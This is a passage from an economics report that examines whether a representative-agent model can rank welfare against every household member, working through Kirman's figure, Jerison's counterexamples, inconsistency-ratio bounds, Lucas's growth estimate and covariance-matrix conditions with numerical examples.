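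The utility function U comes from a standard recipe for fitting preferences to data, due to Sydney Afriat, which Chambers and Echenique also use. The economist gives each observed basket a score V and a positive weight λ. The utility of any basket is then the lowest value, over all the observations, of

**V + λ × (the basket's cost at the prices observed − the amount spent).**

In U, the scores are 0 for the cheap-food basket and 5 for the cheap-fuel basket, and both weights are 1. The economist can choose other scores, but no observed basket's score may exceed the value that the formula gives it from another observation, since the agent would then no longer choose the observed baskets. When food was cheap, the cheap-fuel basket cost 9 more than the household could spend, and when fuel was cheap, the cheap-food basket cost 54 more. With weights of 1, the cheap-fuel score can therefore be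 anything from 54 below the cheap-food score to 9 above it.

Swapping the scores, so that cheap food gets 5 and cheap fuel gets 0, gives another utility function:

**the smaller of x + 4y − 23 and 4x + y − 28.**

An agent with this function is also willing to buy both of the household's baskets, but it prefers cheap food, as Ann and Ben do. Both agents fit the data equally well, so an economist who reports that the household gained from cheap fuel has assumed that conclusion rather than inferred it from the data.

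Real studies do not usually leave so much freedom, because economists assume a particular form for the utility function before fitting it. Someone who assumed fixed spending percentages would see that the household spent 20 out of 28 on food both times and infer the utility function x^(5/7) y^(2/7). That function happens to be right for Ann and Ben, but the ranking would still come from the assumption, which two observations could not have confirmed.

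The problem can arise even without aggregation, because an agent that only has to match two choices can misrepresent a single person's preferences. Suppose Ann lives alone, and an economist uses the same method to fit an agent to her two choices. One possible utility function for the agent is the smaller of x + 4y − 12 and 4x + y − 7. With Ann's income of 12, this agent is willing to buy 8 food and 1 fuel when food is cheap, and 2 food and 4 fuel when fuel is cheap. The agent's utility is 0 in the first case and 5 in the second, although Ann prefers the first.

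Kirman's figure must have the same gap in its evidence. Suppose each person, in the situation they prefer, could have afforded what they bought in the other one. Then their choices reveal their preferences. The pair's combined budget would also have covered their total purchases in the other situation, so any representative agent that matches their total purchases must rank the two situations as they do. The agent can therefore oppose everyone only if the observed choices fail to reveal at least one person's preference. Readers know that preference only because Kirman has drawn the person's indifference curves.

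One more observation can settle which basket the representative agent must prefer. Suppose both goods cost 1 and total income is 14, divided in the same proportions as before, so Ann has 6 and Ben has 8. Ann buys 4 food and 2 fuel, and Ben buys 6 food and 2 fuel, for a total of 10 food and 4 fuel. When food was cheap, the household could have bought this new basket for 26, but it chose 20 food and 2 fuel. In the new situation, it could have bought the cheap-fuel basket of 5 food and 8 fuel for 13, but it chose 10 food and 4 fuel. The cheap-food basket is therefore revealed preferred to the new basket, which is revealed preferred to the cheap-fuel basket. Any agent that matches all three observations must prefer the cheap-food basket to the cheap-fuel basket, as Ann and Ben do. The agent with the utility function U would have bought about 6.2 food and 7.8 fuel in the new situation, so the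 economist would have had to discard it.

Chambers and Echenique, building on earlier work by Varian, prove exactly when a finite set of choices is enough to rank one basket above another. They consider every concave utility function that fits the data and rises with the quantities consumed. These functions all rank basket A above basket B if and only if A is a weighted average of baskets that the data reveal to be at least as good as B, either directly or through a chain, with at least one of those comparisons strict. The average can consist of A alone. With Ann and Ben's two original observations, neither total passes this test against the other, but the cheap-food basket does once the third observation is added.

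Chambers and Echenique also point to conditions under which enough data, covering a rich enough range of budgets, will reveal a person's preferences almost completely. If a representative agent matches a group's demand at every income and every set of prices, an economist therefore has little or no freedom to choose the agent's ranking. If that agent still opposed everyone in the group, a shortage of data could not be the reason.

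### How much of Kirman's verdict this supports

Kirman concludes that the representative agent "should have no future", but he expects economists to keep using it. He quotes Arthur Lewbel, an expert on aggregation, who called most macroeconomic uses of the representative agent an illegitimate way of ignoring real problems, but thought economists were unlikely to give it up because it simplifies their work so much. Kirman compares them to a man who drops his keys in the dark and looks for them under a street light because it is easier to see there.

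Much of Kirman's case does not depend on the figure, including his more concrete evidence from testing models. American consumption responds less to changes in income than economists expected of a single consumer who plans far ahead, and they tried to explain this by giving that consumer increasingly complicated ways of forecasting income. Richard Clarida got a similarly weak response from a model of people who differ only in age and save for retirement. Kirman concludes that the puzzle may exist only because economists insisted on modelling everyone as one person.

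He also argues that economists do not need a representative agent to explain why total demand behaves in an orderly way. Werner Hildenbrand showed that if each higher income class contains a smaller proportion of people, total purchases of a good fall when its price rises, even though this need not be true of each person. Kirman himself preferred models in which varied people deal directly with each other by trading, passing on information and building reputations. Both approaches are alternatives for explaining and predicting what an economy does, but an economist could not use them alone to judge whether a policy had made people better off.

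Kirman's figure supports a narrower conclusion about welfare than the one he drew. It proves that matching a few observed choices does not determine a welfare ranking, so an economist with little data should not trust an agent's preference between two situations merely because the agent predicted the group's purchases in both. But the agent that matches Ann and Ben's combined purchases in every situation agrees with them about welfare, and more observations would have ruled out the agent that disagrees.

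Jerison did not doubt that a representative agent could be Pareto inconsistent, but he thought that banishing such agents for that reason "would be going too far", since the disagreements might be very small or arise only in unrealistic settings. Kirman offered his figure as the intuition behind Jerison's 1984 example, but Jerison's claim is stronger because his agent matches every total. Proving it requires a group whose agent matches every total and still disagrees with every member, and Ann and Ben cannot form such a group.

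## Jerison's counterexample

Jerison's example appeared in a 1984 working paper at the State University of New York at Albany, titled *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*. He published an article under the same title in the *Journal of Public Economic Theory* in 2023. He also published a book chapter on the compensation principle and the representative consumer in 1990, which makes it easy to misdate the result to that year. James Dow and Sergio Werlang circulated their own example in 1986 and published it in 1988.

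The disagreement in the 1984 example is tiny. According to Jerison, a payment of less than 0.5% of the group's total income is enough to make the representative agent agree with the people it represents. In a later version of his 1997 paper, he says that small changes in people's preferences make the known disagreements disappear, and that nobody had settled whether large disagreements could survive such changes.

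### Why a small change cannot produce a disagreement

Suppose prices and incomes change slightly. Ann's money gain is the change in her income minus the change in the cost of what she was already buying. With x_i for the list of quantities person i buys, it is

**dy_i − x_i · dp.**

By Roy's identity, a small change makes Ann better off exactly when her money gain is positive. Adding up everyone's money gains gives

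**Σ(dy_i − x_i · dp) = dy − X · dp,**

where y is total income and X is the group's total purchases. The right-hand side is also the representative agent's money gain, because the agent has the group's income and buys what the group buys.

In the original household, for example, Ann buys 10 units of fuel and Ben buys 30. Suppose the price of fuel rises from 1 to 1.01 and total income rises from 100 to 101, so each gets an extra 0.50. Ann's fuel costs 0.10 more and Ben's costs 0.30 more, so her money gain is 0.40 and his is 0.20. The agent has an extra 1 and its 40 units of fuel cost 0.40 more, so its money gain is 0.60. This is the sum of Ann's and Ben's gains, so if every person gains from a small change, the agent must gain too.

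The same is true of a large change that can be broken into small steps, each of which benefits everyone. The agent can therefore disagree with a unanimous group only if the two situations are some distance apart and somebody loses at some point on every route between them. This restriction doesn't apply to Kirman's figure, because his agent doesn't have to match the group's purchases anywhere along the route.

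### Two people who need the same compensation

Jerison looks for a large disagreement in his 1997 paper. He begins with two people who have homothetic preferences and equal incomes, so by Eisenberg's result they have a Pareto consistent agent. He then changes their preferences without changing how either ranks two particular situations.

Call the two people Ann and Ben again, with new preferences, and let his first good be fuel and his second be food. Food always costs 1 and fuel costs p. Jerison gives each person an income of 1, but the numbers are easier to read if we multiply incomes by 100. Their indirect utilities are

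**Ann: y / p^a, where a = ln(7/4) / ln 2, or about 0.807**

**Ben: y / (p + 1/3).**

Whatever the prices, Ann spends 80.7% of her income on fuel and Ben consumes three units of fuel with each unit of food.

Now suppose the price of fuel doubles from 1 to 2. If Ann's income rises from 100 to 175, her utility stays at 100, because Jerison chose a so that 2^a = 7/4, and 175 / 1.75 = 100. With the same rise in income, Ben's utility stays at 75, because 100 / (4/3) and 175 / (7/3) both equal 75. Both are therefore indifferent between an income of 100 with fuel at 1 and an income of 175 with fuel at 2. Their agent is indifferent too, because its cost of living is the geometric mean of theirs.

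Ann and Ben need different compensation in between. If fuel costs 1.50, Ann needs 138.7 to be as well off as at the start, and Ben needs 137.5.

### Changing purchases only below the starting utility

Jerison next makes both people buy less fuel whenever they are worse off than at the start. If Ann's original utility formula gives a number below 100, or Ben's gives one below 75, call the shortfall d. With incomes in hundreds, Jerison's rule multiplies the person's fuel purchases by

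**e^(−d²).**

The person spends the saved money on food. With only two goods, a person's purchases come from a utility function as long as the person never buys more fuel when its price rises and their income rises by just enough to afford their old basket. The change preserves this property for both Ann and Ben, so each still chooses consistently.

It also preserves their indifference between the two situations. If the price of fuel rises from 1 to 2 in small steps, Ann needs a payment at each step equal to the price rise times the fuel she is buying to stay as well off as before. With these payments she is never worse off than at the start, so she buys as much fuel as she did under her old preferences, and the payments still add up to 75. The same is true of Ben.

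We can calculate how much the agent needs by the same method, using the pair's total purchases. Let c(p) be the income per person that keeps the agent as well off as at the start. Then c(1) = 100, and as the price rises,

**c′(p) = half the fuel that Ann and Ben would buy between them if each had c(p).**

At first, this income is between what Ann needs and what Ben needs, so it is slightly too little for Ann. She falls below her threshold and buys less fuel, which reduces the agent's compensation for the next price rise. Soon the agent's income is too low for Ben, and he cuts back too. The table shows the income per person that each of them needs. The agent's figures after the change are rounded where Jerison does not give them.

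| Price of fuel | Ann | Ben | Agent before the change | Agent after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 108.0 | 107.5 | 107.7 | 107.6 |
| 1.2 | 115.9 | 115.0 | 115.4 | about 112 |
| 1.5 | 138.7 | 137.5 | 138.1 | about 112 |
| 2.0 | 175 | 175 | 175 | below 112.03 |

Once fuel costs 1.20, Ann and Ben would buy almost none of it with the agent's income, so further price rises hardly affect the agent. Jerison calculates that the agent needs an income of less than 112.03 if the price of fuel doubles. The inconsistency ratio, the income the people need divided by the income the agent needs, is therefore more than 175 / 112.03, or 1.56.

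### A problem with the printed numbers

The calculation assumes that these two people have a representative agent after the change. Their total purchases must therefore meet the same condition as each person's purchases. If the price of fuel rises and total income rises by just enough to afford the old total, the two people together must not buy more fuel than before. Jerison says that a numerical check confirms that they do not, but the condition fails with the formula as printed in the 1997 paper.

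Two situations show this. In the first, fuel costs 0.10 and Ann and Ben each have 31. Ann is well above her threshold, but Ben's utility is 71.5, so he buys almost no fuel. In the second, fuel costs 0.20 and they each have 43.75. Ben's utility is 82, and he buys fuel normally.

| | Fuel at 0.10, total income 62 | Fuel at 0.20, total income 87.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Household's fuel | 250.3 | 258.6 |
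| Household's food | 37.0 | 35.8 |
| Cost of the other situation's basket | 61.6 | 87.0 |

In each situation, the household could have afforded the other basket with money to spare. Each basket is therefore revealed preferred to the other, and no single maximiser could have chosen both. The total fails the same test by a smaller margin at some fuel prices between 1 and 2, so excluding very low fuel prices would not solve the problem.

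The problem is the rule's steepness. With both prices at 1, a 2% cut in Ann's income would reduce her fuel purchases from 80.7 units to 1.4. When a little extra money lifts someone back over such a threshold, their fuel purchases can rise by more than the other person's fall. Jerison warns in the same paper that the condition fails if purchases drop too quickly, as they appear to under his printed rule.

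The 56% figure therefore doesn't follow from the example as printed. Another version of the paper from 1997 uses the same price doubling but has 50%, while Jerison's later version has 56% again. The method is sound, though, and a gentler rule gives an agent that does match the household everywhere.

### A version that works at every price

The following numbers are constructed for the purpose. Ann and Ben again have 100 each, and both goods cost 1. Ann spends half her income on fuel, and Ben always consumes one unit of fuel with two units of food. Their indirect utilities are

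**Ann: y / √p**

**Ben: y / (p + 2).**

If the price of fuel quadruples and Ann's and Ben's incomes double, her utility goes from 100 / 1 to 200 / 2 and his from 100 / 3 to 200 / 6, so neither is better or worse off.

As before, the adjustment to a person's purchases applies only when they are worse off than at the start. It multiplies their fuel purchases by r^4, where r is their income divided by the income they would need to be as well off as at the start. With both prices at 1, a 1% cut in Ann's income now makes her buy about 5% less fuel and 3% more food. This is still unusual, since most people don't buy more food when they get poorer, but it is much less extreme than giving up fuel almost entirely.

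To see that the household has a representative agent, let P and Q be the shares of their incomes that Ann and Ben spend on fuel. When both are below their thresholds, P is at most 1/2 and Q is at most s, where s = p / (p + 2). If the price of fuel rises slightly and total income rises by just enough to afford the old total, the change in the household's fuel purchases has the same sign as

**2.5(P + Q)² − 3P − 5sQ.**

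This expression is convex in P and Q, so it is largest at a corner of their range. At P = Q = 0, it is 0. At the other three corners, it is −0.875, −2.5s² and −0.875 + 2.5s − 2.5s², and the last is never above −0.25. The household therefore never buys more fuel after a compensated rise in its price. The calculations are similar when only one person is below the threshold, or neither is, and the result is again negative at every price. The rule has a kink at the threshold, but we can smooth the kink without changing the result.

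With two goods, that is enough to guarantee that an agent maximising some utility function would make the household's total purchases at every income and price. The last column of this table shows the agent's compensation, added up step by step.

| Price of fuel | Ann needs | Ben needs | Agent needs, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 141.4 | 133.3 | 135.1 |
| 3 | 173.2 | 166.7 | 163.7 |
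| 4 | 200 | 200 | 187.2 |

When fuel costs 2, the agent's income is too low for Ann but more than enough for Ben. Ben falls below his threshold once fuel costs about 2.50. At a price of 4, Ann and Ben each need 200, while the agent needs only 187.2, so the inconsistency ratio is about 1.07.

### From indifference to opposition

So far, Ann and Ben are indifferent between the two situations, and the agent prefers the one with expensive fuel and higher incomes. For the agent to be Pareto inconsistent, Ann and Ben must both prefer the situation it ranks lower. Jerison observes that a small price cut in that situation is enough.

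Suppose both prices in the starting situation are 1% lower. Ann and Ben can each buy everything they bought before and have money left over, so they now strictly prefer this situation to having 200 each with fuel at 4. The lower prices also make the agent better off, but it would need only about 196 per person to be equally well off with fuel at 4. It therefore still prefers fuel at 4 with 200 per person.

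A planner who followed the agent would therefore choose the outcome that both people consider worse. The disagreement persists under small changes in the numbers, but not large ones. If Ann and Ben had about 1.6% more income in the starting situation, at the original prices, the agent would no longer prefer the second situation. The disagreement looks larger when measured in the second situation, where the agent would still prefer expensive fuel if incomes were cut by 6%, from 200 to 188.

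### Why the agent can lose track of both people

The example works because, if food always costs 1 and Ann and Ben have equal incomes, the two situations are the only ones in which both are exactly as well off as at the start. At every fuel price between 1 and 4, Ann needs more income than Ben for both to stay at their starting utilities, so equal incomes cannot keep them there, whatever the total.

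If the economy could move between the two situations in small steps that left everyone's utility unchanged, the agent would have to be indifferent between them too. Everyone's money gain would be zero at each step, so the agent's would be zero as well. Jerison credits to his 1984 paper the general result that when the situations among which every individual is indifferent form a connected set (one without separate pieces), the agent must also be indifferent among them. In the example, this set consists of two isolated points, so no such steps link them.

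The points are isolated because Ann and Ben differ in how readily they replace fuel with food. At the start, Ann buys 50 units of fuel and Ben buys 33.3, so the first small price rise hurts Ann more. When fuel costs 4 and each has 200, Ann buys only 25 units while Ben still buys 33.3, so further rises hurt Ben more. Both need the same total compensation, but at different stages.

The household from the start of the report could not produce this pattern, because Ann always spent 20% of her income on fuel and Ben always spent 60%. Every rise in the price of fuel therefore hurt Ben proportionally more, and no change in its price could leave both of them indifferent if their incomes stayed equal.

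Jerison sees no obvious reason to rule out groups whose members differ in their willingness to substitute. But he concedes that his modified preferences are "not completely normal", because both people buy more of the second good when their incomes fall. His method therefore proves that a representative agent can oppose everyone, but showing that this is likely in a real economy takes further evidence.

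### Dow and Werlang's example and jumps in income

Dow and Werlang's 1988 example has a larger disagreement than Jerison's 1984 example. As Jerison points out, their example depends on a special discontinuity in the distribution rule, where a tiny change at some combinations of prices and total income makes individual incomes jump.

The argument about small steps does not apply to such a jump. When incomes change smoothly, a small enough change in prices and total income has only a small effect on each person, and their money gains add up to the agent's. At a jump, someone can lose a large amount while the agent faces almost the same prices and total income, so the calculation for the agent does not reflect that person's loss.

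Some real policies have jumps, such as a benefit that a family loses entirely when its income passes a limit. But a disagreement that depends on a jump can disappear if the rule becomes even slightly more gradual. The example with the gentler threshold has no such jump, because Ann and Ben always split total income equally. So it gives a stronger reason to doubt the agent's welfare judgements, even though the disagreement is only a few percent.

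### A representative agent without an optimal division of income

Samuelson showed that an optimal division of income guarantees a Pareto consistent agent. A defender of the representative agent might hope that the converse also holds, so that whenever a group's purchases look like one person's, its income distribution is optimal by some standard and the agent's welfare is meaningful.

Jerison's 2023 article shows that this inference is invalid. The household that works at every price also shows this. Its representative agent has the opposite preference to Ann and Ben when they agree, so an equal split cannot be optimal for any social welfare function. Yet their total purchases are exactly those of a single maximiser, so no amount of data on total purchases alone would reveal the problem.

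The article also gives conditions under which, if a representative agent exists, the division of income satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. This means that a very small transfer between two people has no first-order effect on social welfare. The division could still make welfare as low as possible, because the first-order conditions hold at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

Jerison connects these first-order conditions to a symmetry that economists could look for in household data. If the social welfare function is additively separable, meaning that it adds up a separate term for each person, satisfying the conditions is essentially equivalent to having this symmetry in the combined purchases of every pair of people. Once people are compensated for the price changes, the effect of the price of bread on a pair's purchases of tea must equal the effect of the price of tea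 on their purchases of bread. Any pair, including Ann and Ben, passes this test automatically when there are only two goods, but the test is demanding when there are more. Data on the whole group's purchases would not show whether each pair passes.

### Why the agent's utility function cannot settle the matter

Jerison argues that a Pareto inconsistent agent need not have strange preferences, because every smooth utility function can belong to one. For any such function, there is some group whose total purchases it generates and whose members sometimes all prefer the option it ranks lower.

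Jerison suggests constructing such a group by starting with people who all have the agent's preferences and then changing their preferences slightly. The changes in their purchases must cancel out in the total so that the agent's utility function stays the same. For example, Ann might buy a little more fuel at certain prices while Ben buys a little less. The agent's utility function can then misrepresent both of their preferences.

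Even the simple utility function food^0.6 × fuel^0.4 from the original household could represent another group but rank two situations in the opposite order from every member. Jerison shows, however, that such disagreements are usually small when the representative agent is this well-behaved. An economist who knows only the agent's utility function cannot tell which group it represents.

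## How large the disagreement can be, and when it cannot arise

Kirman wanted economists to stop using the representative agent, partly because it can prefer one situation to another when everyone it represents prefers the reverse. Jerison thought this would be an overreaction if such disagreements are tiny in the models economists use, so he tried to find out how large they can get.

Jerison's measure, the inconsistency ratio, is 1 when the people and the agent need the same income to compensate them for a price change. The ratio is 1.56 in his printed counterexample and about 1.07 in the version that works at every price.

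### A limit on how far the agent can disagree

Suppose that in situation B the group could have bought everything it bought in situation A and still had money left over. The representative agent must prefer B, because it chose B's basket when it could afford A's. Jerison starts with the lemma that at least one person prefers B too.

To see why, write p for the prices in B, y for total income in B and X(A) for the group's purchases in A. The group had money to spare, so

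**p · X(A) < y.**

The left-hand side is the total cost of everyone's old baskets at the new prices, and the right-hand side is everyone's total new income. So at least one person's new income is more than their old basket would now cost. That person could buy the old basket again and have money left, so they are better off in B.

For example, suppose the original household's total income rises from 100 to 150 when the price of fuel doubles. The old basket of 60 units of food and 40 of fuel now costs 140, so the agent prefers the new situation. Ann has 75 and her old basket costs 60, so she is better off. Ben also has 75, but his old basket costs 80, and he ends up slightly worse off even after buying less fuel.

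The proof requires only that the agent buy the group's totals in A and B, so the lemma also applies to an agent fitted to two situations. Kirman's agent could disagree with both people because, in each situation, the household could not afford the basket it bought in the other.

The lemma does not extend to chains of comparisons. In the version of the counterexample that works at every price, the household's agent prefers 136 each with fuel at 2 to 100 each with fuel at 1, and prefers 200 each with fuel at 4 to both. The first change helps Ben and hurts Ann, the second does the reverse, and Ann and Ben end up exactly as well off as they began. The lemma does not apply to the two changes taken together, because the household's starting basket would have cost 450 at the final prices and the household had only 400.

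### The bounds when one price changes

The lemma limits the inconsistency ratio if we know what the agent buys. Suppose an agent has a total income of 100, and food and fuel each cost 1. The agent always spends half its income on each, so it has Cobb-Douglas preferences, as Ann and Ben did in the original household. If the price of fuel doubles, the agent's cost of living rises by a factor of √2, so it needs 141.4 to be as well off as before.

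Let y be the total income that leaves every actual person exactly as well off as before. The group's old basket of 50 food and 50 fuel now costs 150. If y were more than 150, the group could buy that basket and have money left, and by the lemma somebody would be better off. So y is at most 150.

The lemma also applies in the other direction. After the change, the group buys y/2 units of food and y/4 units of fuel, which would have cost 0.75y at the old prices. If this were less than 100, somebody would prefer the old situation. So y is at least 133.3.

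The inconsistency ratio therefore lies between 133.3 / 141.4 and 150 / 141.4, or 0.943 and 1.061, so the agent's estimate of the compensation people need is wrong by at most about 6%. The same calculation gives the limits for other price changes.

| Fuel price multiplied by | People need | Agent needs | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 104.8 to 105 | 104.9 | 0.999 to 1.001 |
| 2 | 133.3 to 150 | 141.4 | 0.943 to 1.061 |
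| 4 | 160 to 250 | 200 | 0.80 to 1.25 |
| 10 | 181.8 to 550 | 316.2 | 0.57 to 1.74 |

The limits are tight for the price changes that most policies cause, but very loose for a tenfold increase. They are furthest apart when the agent spends equally on the two goods, although the upper limit is very slightly higher, at 1.0615, when the agent spends about 44% of its income on fuel. Jerison thinks better bounds probably exist, so the true maximum may be smaller.

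The upper limit of 150 depends only on what the group bought at the start, so it holds for any group with that starting basket, even one without a representative agent. An economist who wrongly assumed that such a group had this Cobb-Douglas agent could understate the compensation people need by at most about 6%.

### Why a large disagreement needs unusual purchases

In Jerison's printed counterexample, the 175 that each person needed is unsurprising, because it is close to the 177.9 that their average starting basket would have cost. The ratio was large because the agent needed less than 112.03. The agent needed so little because Ann and Ben almost stopped buying fuel once their incomes fell slightly short.

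A homothetic agent cannot behave like this, because at given prices it spends the same share of its budget on fuel at every income. Jerison concludes that disagreements must be small for ordinary price changes if the agent is homothetic, even if the people it represents are not. This matters because most macroeconomic models have a homothetic agent.

He also rules out large disagreements when people receive fixed shares of total income and all goods are normal. A good is normal if people buy more of it when their income rises, and inferior if they buy less. Suppose the agent's income is 1 less than Ann needs. If food is normal, she doesn't buy more of it when her income is lower, so she cuts her fuel spending by at most 1. This limit prevents a small shortfall from growing quickly.

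Let g be half the largest gap between what Ann and Ben need as the price of fuel rises. If both goods are normal and Ann and Ben have equal incomes, the agent's shortfall when fuel costs p is at most g(p − 1). In the printed example, g is about 0.62, so with normal goods the agent would have needed at least 174.3 when the price doubled, and the ratio would have been below 1.005.

Jerison's 1997 text and the abstract of his 2006 version differ in how they describe the role of Giffen goods, which people buy more of when the price rises. In 1997, he wrote that his example has a Giffen good for all the actual consumers. In the 2006 abstract, he claimed more generally that disagreements this large require a Giffen good for the representative consumer.

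The two statements are compatible. With fixed income shares, a good that is Giffen for everyone is also Giffen for the agent, because the agent buys the sum of what they buy. But a good can be Giffen for the agent without being Giffen for every person. In the version of the counterexample that works at every price, food is Giffen for Ann, Ben and the agent. If the price of food rises by 1% from its starting level, Ann's food purchases rise from 50 units to about 50.5 and Ben's rise from 66.7 to about 67.1. The 2006 condition is more useful to an economist who has only totals, because it is about the group's purchases. Convincing examples of Giffen goods are rare, and they would be even rarer for a whole country.

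### Lucas's estimate of what growth is worth

We can reproduce the 42% cut in initial consumption that Lucas's agent would accept for 6% growth instead of 3% by assuming that the agent adds up the logarithm of its consumption in every future year, giving each year 0.95 times the weight of the year before. Faster growth adds t × ln(1.06/1.03), or about 0.0287t, to log consumption in year t. The weighted average of t is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so faster growth is worth as much as adding 19 × 0.0287 = 0.545 to log consumption in every year. A cut of 1 − e^(−0.545), or 42%, cancels this gain.

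Jerison asks whether such a strong preference for growth could come from a Pareto inconsistent agent. In his model, growth rises because the interest rate rises, which makes consumption now more expensive relative to consumption later. He treats all consumption up to a chosen date as one good and all consumption after it as another.

Two people each receive half the total wealth. Jerison gives one of them extreme preferences, so that over the relevant range of prices this person buys less early consumption as they get richer. Jerison sets the other person's purchases equal to the rest of the agent's total, so the two people together buy what the agent buys. Jerison then finds wealth levels at which both people are indifferent between the low interest rate and the high one, and compares the wealth they need with the wealth the agent needs.

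He does this for two sets of parameters. Example B takes its parameters from a study of taxes and growth by Nancy Stokey and Sergio Rebelo. Example C uses the logarithmic preferences described above. In both, σ measures how much the agent dislikes uneven consumption over time, and the dividing date is the one that makes the ratio largest.

| | Example B | Example C |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each year relative to the last | 0.97 | 0.95 |
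| σ | 2 | 1 |
| Interest rate that gives 3% growth | 9.37% | 8.4% |
| Interest rate that gives 6% growth | 15.8% | 11.58% |
| Dividing date, in years | 59 | 30 |
| Largest disagreement the lemma allows | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| Inconsistency ratio | 1.0217 | just under 1.034 |

Although the price of early consumption relative to late consumption rises from 5.43 to 14.67 in Example B, the people need only about 2% more wealth than the agent. In Example C, they need about 3.4% more, which would reduce the acceptable cut in initial consumption from 42% to about 40%. If the disagreement were as large as the lemma allows, the acceptable cut would still be about 35%.

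Jerison believes his examples are close to the worst possible for this range of prices, but he does not prove it. He adds that the disagreement would be even smaller if both goods were normal for both people. So Pareto inconsistency is not a plausible explanation for Lucas's result.

But a small inconsistency ratio does not imply that every American would accept Lucas's trade. The ratio compares the agent with people who are all indifferent between the same two situations, whereas real people differ in patience. By the same formula, someone who gives each year 0.93 times the weight of the year before would accept a cut of up to 32%, and someone who gives it 0.97 times the weight would accept up to 60%. The less patient person would therefore refuse a 42% cut.

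### When a group has a representative agent

Apart from the lemma, these results apply only to groups that have a representative agent. Jerison works out which groups do by using what he calls a covariance matrix. It measures a side effect of price changes that has no equivalent for a single person.

Suppose fuel costs 1% more in the original household, and total income rises by 0.40, just enough to afford the old total basket. Ann and Ben each get 0.20, but Ann's old basket costs only 0.10 more, while Ben's costs 0.30 more. Ann therefore has 0.10 more than she needs to buy her old basket, and Ben has 0.10 less than he needs. This has the same effect as transferring 0.10 from Ben to Ann. Since she spends 20% of extra money on fuel and he spends 60%, the transfer reduces the household's fuel purchases by 0.04.

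The matrix records these effects for every pair of goods. It combines two facts about each person. The first is marginal spending, m_ij, the quantity of good j that person i would buy with one more unit of money. The other is adjusted demand, z_ik, which is roughly how much total income would have to rise to compensate person i for a one-unit rise in the price of good k. Adjusted demand takes account of any change in the person's income under the distribution rule. If D_i(y, p) is the income that the rule gives person i, then

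**z_ik = (x_ik − ∂D_i/∂p_k) / (∂D_i/∂y).**

With fixed income shares, this is simply what the person buys divided by their share of total income. The entry of the matrix for goods j and k is

**C_jk = Σ (∂D_i/∂y) m_ij (z_ik − X_k).**

This is a covariance between marginal spending on good j and adjusted demand for good k, with each person weighted by the share of any extra income they receive. It is positive if the people who need the most compensation for a rise in the price of k also tend to spend the most of any extra money on j.

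The effect of a compensated price rise on the group's purchases is the sum of its effects on each person's purchases, minus C. For any single maximiser, these effects must have the symmetry described earlier for bread and tea. Each person's responses are symmetric, so the group's are symmetric only if C is too. If C is not symmetric, the group has no representative agent.

If C is also positive semidefinite, a representative agent exists. Roughly, this second condition means that the hidden transfers never increase purchases of the goods that have become more expensive.

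### Why symmetry is fragile

For two people who split their income equally, the matrix has a simple form:

**C_jk = ½ (m_1j − m_2j)(x_1k − x_2k).**

It is symmetric when the differences in how the two people spend extra money are proportional to the differences in what they already buy. With only two goods, this is always true. If Ann spends more on food than Ben out of the same income, she must spend that much less on fuel, and any difference in how they split extra money between food and fuel must balance in the same way.

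With three goods, the differences between two people's purchases need not be proportional to the differences in how they spend extra income. Suppose bread, tea and coal each cost 1, and Ann and Ben have 50 each. Ann buys 20 bread, 20 tea and 10 coal, and Ben buys 10 bread, 20 tea and 20 coal. If both have homothetic preferences, Ann spends 0.40 of an extra 1 on bread, 0.40 on tea and 0.20 on coal, while Ben spends 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. In this case the differences in purchases (10, 0 and −10) are proportional to the differences in extra spending (0.20, 0 and −0.20), so the matrix is symmetric.

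Suppose Ann's preferences change slightly, so that she spends 0.39 of the extra money on bread and 0.41 on tea. If the price of bread rises, the hidden transfer moves money from Ann to Ben, because she buys more bread. Total tea purchases fall slightly, because she would have spent more of that money on tea than he does. If the price of tea rises, there is no hidden transfer, because both buy the same amount of tea. The matrix is no longer symmetric, so this household has no representative agent.

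In larger groups, one pair's asymmetry can cancel another's, but only by coincidence, so Jerison concludes that a typical economy with more than two goods has no representative agent. A model with a single agent could still predict the household's purchases very well, because moving one penny in the pound from bread to tea hardly changes them. The result shows that an exact match is rare, but not how bad the best approximation is.

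Some groups with a representative agent are more realistic than Eisenberg's. Jerison considers a widely used family of demand models in which budget shares change with the logarithm of income. One example gives person i the indirect utility

**v_i = [ln y_i − ln a_i(p)] / b(p).**

People can have different tastes through a_i(p), but b(p) must be the same for everyone. Doubling a person's income therefore lowers the share they spend on food by the same number of percentage points, whoever they are. Richer people spend a smaller share of their income on food, consistent with Engel's law. With fixed income shares θ_i, the matrix is symmetric and positive semidefinite. The fixed shares also maximise Σθ_i v_i at all prices, so Samuelson's condition holds and the agent is Pareto consistent. The formula fails at very high incomes, where the share spent on food would become negative, but it fits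 a wider range of behaviour than homothetic preferences.

### What household spending data support

With fixed income shares, positive semidefiniteness is equivalent to the pattern described earlier, in which people's purchases spread further apart when all their incomes rise by the same amount. Jerison claims that French, British and American households fit this pattern, citing his work with Wolfgang Härdle and Werner Hildenbrand and later studies by Hildenbrand and Alois Kneip. Researchers can test for the pattern statistically without assuming a particular form for people's demands.

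Whether the pattern appears can depend on how narrowly goods are categorised. If only poorer households buy some good, such as a cheap brand of margarine, a rise in everyone's income can make households' purchases more alike. Narrow categories are more likely to include such goods, so the evidence for the pattern is stronger because it held across the 60 categories in the French data. But those categories were still much broader than individual brands.

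This evidence supports only part of what a defender needs. A test of dispersion cannot detect asymmetry, because it uses only the average of the bread-tea entry and the tea-bread entry. Yet every group with a representative agent must satisfy symmetry. Such a group need not satisfy positive semidefiniteness, which usually still holds after small changes in preferences.

### Two people and two goods

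Jerison's Proposition 5 gives a sufficient condition for Pareto consistency that does not involve a social welfare function. If a community with two people and two goods has a representative agent, and the covariance matrix is nonzero at all prices and income levels, then the agent is Pareto consistent.

The proof involves finding a point where Ann, Ben and the representative agent would all need the same increase in total income to compensate them for a small rise in the price of fuel. It holds the price of food fixed and plots total income against the price of fuel. Each one's indifference curve shows how much total income must rise to compensate them as fuel becomes more expensive, so its slope is their adjusted demand for fuel. The agent's slope is a weighted average of Ann's and Ben's.

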